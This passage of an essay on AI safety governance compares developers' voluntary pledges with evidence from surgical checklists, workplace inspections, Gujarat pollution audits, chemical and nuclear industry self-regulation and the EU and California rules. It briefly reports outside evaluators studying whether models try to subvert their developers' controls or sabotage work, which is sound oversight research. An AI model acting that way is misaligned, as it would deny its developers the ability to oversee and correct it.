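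| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A does not adopt** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both do best if both adopt. A developer that adopts alone does worst, because it loses ground while the danger from its rival remains. Suppose A thinks that B will adopt with probability p. A can then work out the average result of each choice:

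- If A adopts, it expects 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p.
- If A does not adopt, it expects 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p.

Adopting is at least as good as holding back when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p is at least 2/3. If A thinks B has an even chance of adopting, A expects 2 from adopting and 2.5 from holding back. A may therefore decide against the safeguard even if it sincerely wants both to adopt.

The airline game that students played was less hopeful, because a player gained by defecting even when certain that the other would cooperate. Here a developer does best by adopting if it is sure its rival will too, so the obstacle is doubt about what the rival will do.

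Planning does not remove that doubt. An if-then plan can make A more likely to do what it has decided, but it does not change p, A's estimate of what B will do. B could publish a plan too, but A has reason to discount it, because B gains if A adopts whether or not B does. B gets 4 instead of 0 if it has adopted and 3 instead of 2 if it has not. B would therefore want A to believe its promise even if it did not intend to keep it. B can also rewrite the plan later, which makes its promise even weaker.

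Verification can raise p because it depends less on B's word. Suppose A starts at 50%, and an inspector who is right 90% of the time reports that B has the safeguard. A's estimate rises to 90%, which makes adopting worth 3.6 to A, compared with 2.9 for holding back. If the inspector were right only 60% of the time, A's estimate would rise only to 60%, still below the two-thirds threshold for adopting.

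Reliable verification also lets A plan to adopt only if B does. If A can see B's choice before acting, A gets 4 when B adopts and 2 when B does not, for an average of 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. That is better than never adopting for any p above zero, so A no longer has to be two-thirds sure of B. The condition protects A from the worst outcome, adopting alone.

Companies' support in 2026 for slowing down together partly follows this pattern. Anthropic's two promises to delay cover the situations in which it would lose least by waiting, because no rival is close or every close rival is taking comparable care. It makes no such promise when rivals are close and their safeguards are uncertain. OpenAI went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but also promised that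 OpenAI would stop work on systems it could not make safe, without making this depend on its rivals.

Anthropic's condition is hard to meet because it covers every relevant competitor. If a safeguard is worthwhile only when all of five rivals adopt it, and each decides independently, Anthropic would have to be about 92% sure of each one to be two-thirds sure of all five. Companies can also damage one another's confidence, because a developer that withdraws a pledge out of doubt about its rivals gives them a reason to doubt it. Mowshowitz describes critics who ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

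The game's conclusion depends on its payoffs. If adopting safeguards alone put a developer at little disadvantage, as Anthropic found with ASL-3, it could do so without knowing what its rivals were doing. If a lone holdout got 5 instead of 3, holding out would be the better choice whatever the other developer did, and verification would help only if the inspectors' findings had consequences, such as a penalty. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers, and companies under commercial pressure have a motive to say they cannot act alone.

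If each developer will stop only after seeing the other stop, neither will stop, so conditional promises need a common starting date or someone who can confirm that both sides are ready. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty between governments for this purpose. It argues that once the most powerful nations have signed, each has an interest in checking that the others comply. The proposal treats if-then commitments as one part of the solution, but a reply objects that they could let everyone race to the threshold and merely hope they can stop there.

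## Trials that tried to change what organizations do

Reliable checks could help developers that are each waiting for the other to act, but checking an organization does not always change what it does. In other industries, researchers have given hospitals a checklist or a report on their own performance, and have compared workplaces and factories that received inspectors or independent auditors with others that did not. These studies are closer to an AI company's situation than experiments on student committees, because they measure what organizations did in their ordinary work. Some of the interventions had no detectable effect. The clearest success, a trial of pollution auditors in India, changed what the auditors reported and reduced the factories' pollution.

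### Surgical checklists

A World Health Organization campaign for safer surgery, begun in 2007, produced a 19-item checklist. The operating team goes through it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre, according to *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list*. The checklist resembles a collective if-then plan, with cues obvious to everyone in the room.

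Researchers first tested the WHO surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, which differed widely in wealth (*Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel in hospitals*). In the famous 2009 results, deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36% (*Surgical checklists*). *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* calls this study randomized, but it compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist. Such a comparison cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of other changes, such as staff taking more care because researchers were watching.

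Ontario's hospitals later had to adopt surgical checklists. A before-and-after study there found that deaths fell by only 8.5%, which could have been chance. Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, note that complications did not fall significantly either. Other before-and-after studies gave results in between.

| Where | Change in deaths after the checklist |
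|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight cities | −47% |
| All acute hospitals in Scotland | −36.6% |
| A large Australian hospital | −23.3% |
| Italy | −27% within 90 days, no difference within 30 |
| Ontario | −8.5%, not significant |

The Scottish study covered about 5.5 million patients and has an advantage over the others because it also followed patients who did not have surgery. Their death rate did not improve similarly, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the improvement among surgical patients. But *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* points out that Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the checklist may not account for all the improvement.

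Relative changes can also make the benefit look larger than it is. In developed countries, up to about 8 in 1,000 patients die after major surgery. At that rate, a 47% reduction would save almost four lives per 1,000 operations, and an 8.5% reduction fewer than one. Hospitals with bad results have more room to improve. In *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, complications fell from 21.4% of patients to 5.5% at a site in the Philippines, and from 12.4% to 8.0% at an English site.

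The results may also have been uneven because hospitals adopted the same checklist in different ways. Suppose the list asks whether the patient has received antibiotics. In a trained team, a nurse reads the question aloud, everyone stops, and the anaesthetist answers. In a hospital that has adopted the checklist in name only, the nurse may tick the box during the operation without asking anyone. Both hospitals would have a completed form, but only the trained team could have caught a missed dose.

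Several findings support this explanation. *Compliance and Effectiveness* cites studies in which teams knew about the checklist but carried it out incompletely, most often because individual members, especially senior doctors, resisted. After wide adoption elsewhere had produced uneven results, a programme in South Carolina offered hospitals twelve steps for introducing the checklist, including a leadership team of clinicians and executives. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, explain that they designed the programme because using the checklist well requires surgical teams to change their behaviour. This evidence is indirect, though, and the eight pilot hospitals differed from Ontario's in much more than training. A firm answer would require a trial that gave every hospital the checklist but only some the training.

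AI developers have similar tools. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 included an "assurance checklist". Sato, of METR, later explained that the public version left out some wording and details, and that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. Google's and Inflection's pre-launch trust and safety assessments serve a similar purpose.

Like the surgical checklist, a release checklist has a clear cue, but a "no" is far more disruptive. A surgical team can usually give a missing dose of antibiotics within minutes, while a release team that finds a missing test may have to delay the launch for weeks. Releases are also rare, so nobody can compare hundreds of them before and after a checklist is introduced. A signed release checklist is therefore weak evidence of a safeguard unless outsiders can also see what happened when an answer was "no".

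### Measured feedback

Hospitals and health systems often use audit and feedback, which means measuring how well clinicians follow recommended practice and telling them the result. A clinic might learn that it gave the right drug to 60% of eligible patients, while similar clinics gave it to 80%. Clinicians who receive such a report already agree that patients should get the drug, so they don't need persuading. *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions* describes learning of a shortfall as a cue for action, which helps people who are both motivated and able to close it.

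Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, has pooled trials of feedback to clinicians several times. Its 2012 edition covered 140 randomized trials and found that feedback raised compliance with recommended practice by a median of 4.3 percentage points. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.5 to 16 points, and a quarter of the interventions had no effect or made things worse. If half of the clinicians would have followed the recommendation without feedback, the median gain corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.11, the same as in the trial that prompted employees to plan their flu vaccination.

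The 2003 edition had found a median gain of 7 points in 47 studies. The editions selected studies differently, so the fall may not mean much, but the estimate did not grow as evidence accumulated. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, which reanalysed the trials, argues that researchers kept adding trials without learning much about when feedback helps or how to improve it.

The Cochrane reviewers did compare trials with larger and smaller gains. Feedback seemed to work better in five conditions, which *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* lists:

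- performance was low to begin with;
- a supervisor or colleague delivered the feedback;
- clinicians received it more than once;
- it came both in writing and in conversation;
- it included explicit targets and an action plan.

An action plan is the nearest thing in this research to an if-then plan for an organization, though many are just lists of tasks with no cue for when to start. Feedback alone shows a clinic that it is falling short, and a plan adds who will do what about it. It is hard to tell from these results whether the plan itself adds anything. The reviewers compared different trials, and researchers who wrote action plans may also have chosen more willing clinics or visited them more often. The feature also combines a target with a plan, so the target could explain any benefit. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* reports larger gains when feedback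 includes specific suggestions, but a suggestion can help by giving people new information as well as by helping them plan.

A trial could test whether help with an action plan improves on feedback alone by giving every clinic feedback and only some of them that help. If the help raised compliance from 50% to 52%, researchers would need about 9,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, assuming each patient's care was independent of the others'. They would need more in practice, because patients at the same clinic tend to receive similar care.

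Published evaluations give AI developers a kind of feedback. The Future of Life Institute's grades and the transparency index's scores meet two of the conditions for larger gains, because they are issued regularly and many of the companies score low. But they come from critics and researchers rather than a supervisor or colleague, and they are not targets that the companies have accepted. The transparency index prompted companies to disclose information about weight security, but they may not have changed their practices.

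METR's feedback comes closer to a clinical audit because it covers work inside the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out while they work. The report assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. A second round with the same measures could show whether the companies had improved, but without a comparison group it could not show that the feedback caused the improvement.

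### Workplace inspections

Feedback leaves people to decide whether to act on it, while an inspector can penalize the violations they find. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulators had picked at random for inspection. It compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited, using records from 1996 to 2006.

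The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at inspected firms with the change at comparison firms. If injuries fell from ten a year to eight at inspected firms and from ten to nine at comparison firms, one of the two prevented injuries would be attributed to inspection and the other to a general trend. By this estimate, inspections reduced injuries by about 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. They had no detectable effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or the chance of going out of business.

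The paper's title calls the inspections randomized, but the study is weaker than a randomized trial. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulators had drawn the inspected firms, so they chose comparison firms themselves, matching by industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate, but noted that inspected and comparison firms had followed similar trends before the inspections, which gives some confidence in the result.

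The researchers counted workers' compensation claims, so the drop might only mean that firms discouraged workers from reporting injuries. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would reduce the number of claims more than their total cost. But total cost fell more than the number of claims did, so the average claim cost about 18% less. This fits a real fall in serious injuries better than it fits concealment.

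The study cannot show why inspections worked. Fines, the inspectors' advice, or managers paying attention to safety for a few weeks could each explain the result. The size of the benefit elsewhere is also uncertain. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but that estimate extrapolates from single-site firms in California's high-injury industries.

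These firms did not invite the inspectors or negotiate what they could see. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly given outsiders access by agreement, and usually late. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the finished model also cannot tell whether the company monitors all internal use or how staff respond to an alarm.

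### Auditors who do not depend on the plant

Even an outside auditor with full access may write what the client wants to read. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its pollution audits. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. The market undermined these rules. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. At most plants, taking the required readings would have cost more than that, so many auditors probably skipped some. The regulator did not trust the reports and hardly used them.

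Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part for two years, and the researchers randomly chose half of them for a package of four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
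- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

The researchers also had the agency repeat readings at a random sample of the plants that kept the old system. In 29% of those audits, the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit. Auditors at the plants with the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading within the limit, which puts their rate at about 6%.

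Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey of all the plants found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those with the new arrangement, and that the dirtiest plants had cut the most. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closure, for readings far above the limit. Without that threat, honest audits might not have reduced pollution.

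Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new scheme. Dishonesty therefore depended less on the individual auditor than on who hired and paid them. More ethics training would not have addressed this cause, much as Vlasceanu argued about AI engineers.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They did find some evidence, from outside the randomized comparison, that linking pay to accuracy helped. An organization that copies only one part, such as independent funding, cannot assume that it will get the whole effect. Duflo and colleagues also acknowledge that a result from factories in one Indian state may not hold in other industries.

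### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers began admitting outside assessors to their offices. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The month before, it had promised stronger outside assessment, both independently and by signing the White House accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

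Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company-supplied equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their publications but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations, whose tasks are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement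 learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail, and readers can compare them with METR's terms at Anthropic and with the audits in Gujarat.

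| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed fee | METR's donors | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | The public was not the audience; reports went to the regulator | The same | Certain sensitive information | Non-public information, on request, and all results on internal-only models |

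The AI arrangements have moved furthest from the old Gujarat system on payment. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of the leading developers. It does use a significant number of free tokens from those companies, the units in which they charge for their models. Goodfire has closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

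The company still chooses its assessor, whereas a plant in the Gujarat trial could not dismiss an auditor who found too much pollution. Transluce expects to begin a fuller assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details, so its first report will appear while its future access is undecided. Even an honest assessor in that position might word its findings cautiously. However, Transluce can publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, and a developer that dropped a well-known assessor after a critical report would attract attention, which Gujarat plants that were free to switch auditors did not face.

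Outside researchers have complained mainly about access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo Research, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can disclose a refusal. These rules limit the assessors most where interviews have been most useful, because employees know when a test was dropped from the schedule. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that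 it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself writes that its access is not "employee-like".

#### What the first reports show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but used its power to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

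Redaction had mattered much less in earlier work. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance. In the report on four companies in early 2026, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The change may reflect the topic rather than a less open company, because research on how to speed up AI development is more valuable to a rival than most safety evidence. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers cannot check it without seeing the evidence.

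Even so, the access produced a correction to the public record. Anthropic's public August risk report said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private data, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

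An estimate just on the comfortable side of a line resembles the pollution readings in Gujarat. But Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, whereas Anthropic gave METR the private report without removing its doubts and allowed the disagreement to become public. The episode is better read as evidence that an outsider with access can make a company's public account more accurate, which was half of what the Gujarat trial achieved. The trial also changed what the plants did, and matching that would require the company to change its conduct. Gujarat's plants faced a regulator who could close them, while METR and Transluce can only publish what they find and tell the company. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has more power over OpenAI than an outside reader does.

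### Could anyone run a trial on AI developers?

None of the evidence on AI developers described so far comes from a randomized trial. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit assessors, and nobody randomly withheld assessors from similar companies. If either company's safeguards improve next year, the assessors may be the reason, or the company may have admitted them because it was already taking safety more seriously.

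A trial across companies would be too small to be informative. If twelve developers took part and researchers randomly sent assessors to six, the two groups would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. That is roughly six times the effect on pollution in the Gujarat trial, which had 473 plants.

A trial inside one company is more realistic, because a large developer runs many safety evaluations. An outside team could repeat a random fifth of them without warning and compare the results, as the technical agency did in Gujarat. To test whether these checks change conduct, the company could tell some randomly chosen research teams about them before the others. The teams would talk to one another, so those still waiting might also become more careful, making the effect look smaller than it was. The company would also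 have to let the outside team publish the result if the repeated evaluations did not match the originals.

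## Voluntary programmes and legal duties: records from other industries and from AI

A randomized trial of voluntary commitments across AI developers is unlikely, but other industries have been making public promises for longer. American chemical manufacturers promised to pollute less, more than a thousand companies set carbon targets for 2020, and the owners of American nuclear plants agreed to inspect one another. The plant owners have the best record of the three, and they also faced the heaviest consequences for falling short. All this evidence is observational. Companies chose whether to make a promise, so researchers have to separate the promise's effect from existing differences between the companies that made one and those that didn't.

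### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

American opinion of the chemical industry worsened sharply in the 1980s, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices for areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

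The codes set out what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

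King and Lenox used the toxic release reports that American factories must file with the government. They covered 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

Companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more for their size and type of business, so a direct comparison would have made the programme look harmful. King and Lenox instead compared how fast members and non-members improved relative to similar plants, adjusting for their starting level of pollution, size, visibility and dependence on chemicals. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

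Researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between companies. In this comparison, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. But only companies that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the programme's effect in such a comparison, and membership changed little, from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not helped. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, or improved in ways that the data did not cover, such as preventing accidents.

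Members of Responsible Care improved no faster after the programme began in 1990 than they had before. The programme could easily have looked like a success, because the industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half over the ten years and the improvement sped up after 1990, but the speed-up came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to those companies.

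Membership may not have helped because heavy polluters joined to hide among better companies, which economists call adverse selection, or because members formally adopted the rules without doing the work, which they call moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, because one company's failure harms the whole industry. AI pledges may have attracted a different sort of company, since the first to sign the White House commitments in 2023 later scored better than those that followed. If so, comparing signatories with non-signatories would make the pledge look more effective than it was, whereas in the chemical industry the same comparison made the programme look worse.

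From 2005, the association required outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Because companies chose whether to join, they used instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a company joins but have no other effect on its pollution. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, likewise found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that the certifiers examined how a company managed its environmental work, not how much it emitted.

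### Corporate climate targets for 2020

Carbon targets are easier to judge because they have a number and a date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. They used companies' responses to CDP, an organization that collects climate data, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it bought.

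| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Never reported the outcome | 320 | 31% |

When 2020 arrived, Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its earlier climate target in its financial statements and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

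Some companies that stopped reporting had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. Jiang and colleagues could calculate outcomes for the non-reporting companies that had promised to cut total emissions, and 63% of them would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320 non-reporting companies, about 202 would have missed, and the failure rate would be about 28% instead of 8%. The pandemic does not explain why companies stopped reporting, since only 15% of them stopped in 2020.

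The media reported the failures of only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and all three had disclosed the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to missed targets in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. By contrast, companies' ratings and media coverage had improved when they first announced their targets.

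The few companies that did attract attention may have been penalised for their honesty. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell about 4% and 6% more than the market's movements would predict after articles about their missed targets, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest why a company might prefer silence. Similarly, an AI developer that explains why it is weakening a pledge, as Anthropic did, gives critics something to quote, while one that never publishes a framework attracts less notice.

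Legal pressure did not clearly help either. Companies in countries that required environmental disclosure reported meeting their targets less often than companies elsewhere (57% against 71%) and let them disappear more often (34% against 22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. Another possibility is that claims of success are less reliable where the law requires less disclosure.

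### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that owned nuclear plants realized that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, since electricity can come from other sources. One chief executive told the others, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

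GAO, Congress's audit agency, explains in its review *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, and that the utilities did not intend it to replace the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO's president shows the grades to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote one chief executive who called this "management by embarrassment".

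Financial and legal consequences reinforce the embarrassment of a poor rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The plants' mutual insurer charges top-rated plants lower premiums, and requires a utility to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. INPO can also share its concerns with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant.

The best-known case is Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in the 1980s. INPO repeatedly found serious problems there that managers did not fix, and employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and the company's top managers lost their jobs. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

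INPO works largely in private. It first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but their wording became so cautious that they lost much of their value. It now sends each report only to the owner of the inspected plant, and its former chief executive said that this made discussions franker. Outside assessors of AI developers may likewise word their reports more cautiously when more of the text will be published.

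American nuclear plants have had no major accident since Three Mile Island, and unplanned shutdowns have become rarer. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but they also list other causes. The NRC changed its own oversight, fewer and more experienced companies came to run the plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Researchers can't isolate INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members, because every American operator belonged to it.

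The industry also had little reason to take risks for profit while the government set its prices. Taylor and Wolak warned that this was changing as plants began to sell into open markets. Nuclear power cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to produce, and the market price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn $3 million an hour, giving its operator a strong reason to put off a safety shutdown. AI developers already compete for customers, so an institute modelled on INPO would face this pressure from the start.

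### What separates kept pledges from broken ones

| Programme | Measurable terms | Outside check | Cost of failing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | No, mostly management practices | No | Expulsion possible but not used | Members improved no faster than others |
| Responsible Care after certification | Mostly management practices | Yes | Not certified | No detectable average gain in emissions or accidents |
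| Carbon targets for 2020 | Yes | Little | None detected | 61% reported success, 31% went silent |
| INPO | Yes, a grade for each plant | Yes, by peers and the regulator | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | Safety improved, for several reasons |

Each condition seems to depend on the others. Carbon targets were measurable, but companies could abandon them without penalty. Certifiers checked chemical companies' practices, but those practices did not necessarily reduce pollution. INPO had clear grades, expert inspectors and the backing of a regulator. King reached a similar conclusion in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which says effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, evaluate members impartially, and often use third parties to check them.

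The power to expel members also matters, but only if they would lose something by leaving. A nuclear operator without INPO might struggle to get insurance, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association could still sell chemicals. These conclusions rest on a handful of programmes that differ in many ways, so the conditions suggest what to look for but are not a tested formula.

King and Lenox also note that fishermen who agree to limit their catch protect the fish they live on, whereas chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which they could also do by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. AI companies have reason to protect both what they depend on and their reputation. When the White House Accord was signed in September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended,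 according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Three AI measures against these conditions

| Measure | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Testing, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents, protecting the model from theft | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
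| California's SB 53, for large developers | Publishing a safety framework and following it, publishing a report with each new model, reporting critical incidents | The state attorney general, with protection for employees who report dangers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | A safety team, an outside auditor, controls and a board review | The auditor that the company hires, and its board | No legal penalty |

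#### The EU AI Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk.

The Act comes closest to meeting all the conditions. The checker does not depend on the company, the fines can be large, and the Commission can keep a model out of the European market, a penalty equivalent to losing insurance. A company also cannot remove a legal duty by withdrawing a voluntary commitment. Meta declined to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

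The Act's terms are less precise than a carbon target. For instance, a provider must give its model an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and officials and companies may disagree about what that means. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation.

#### California's SB 53

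SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased model weights. The law therefore requires these companies to do some of what they promised voluntarily at the White House and in Seoul.

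SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own published frameworks. The attorney general can sue a developer that ignores a demanding threshold in its framework, but has less to enforce if the framework is vague. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, as companies facing disclosure rules may have had when they let their carbon targets disappear. SB 53 makes weakened commitments easier to see, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

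The penalty for one violation is small, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover and a far smaller share for a company such as Google. No government inspector routinely checks whether a developer follows its framework, so enforcement relies on incident reports, public documents and employees who come forward.

#### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. It had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the companies, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

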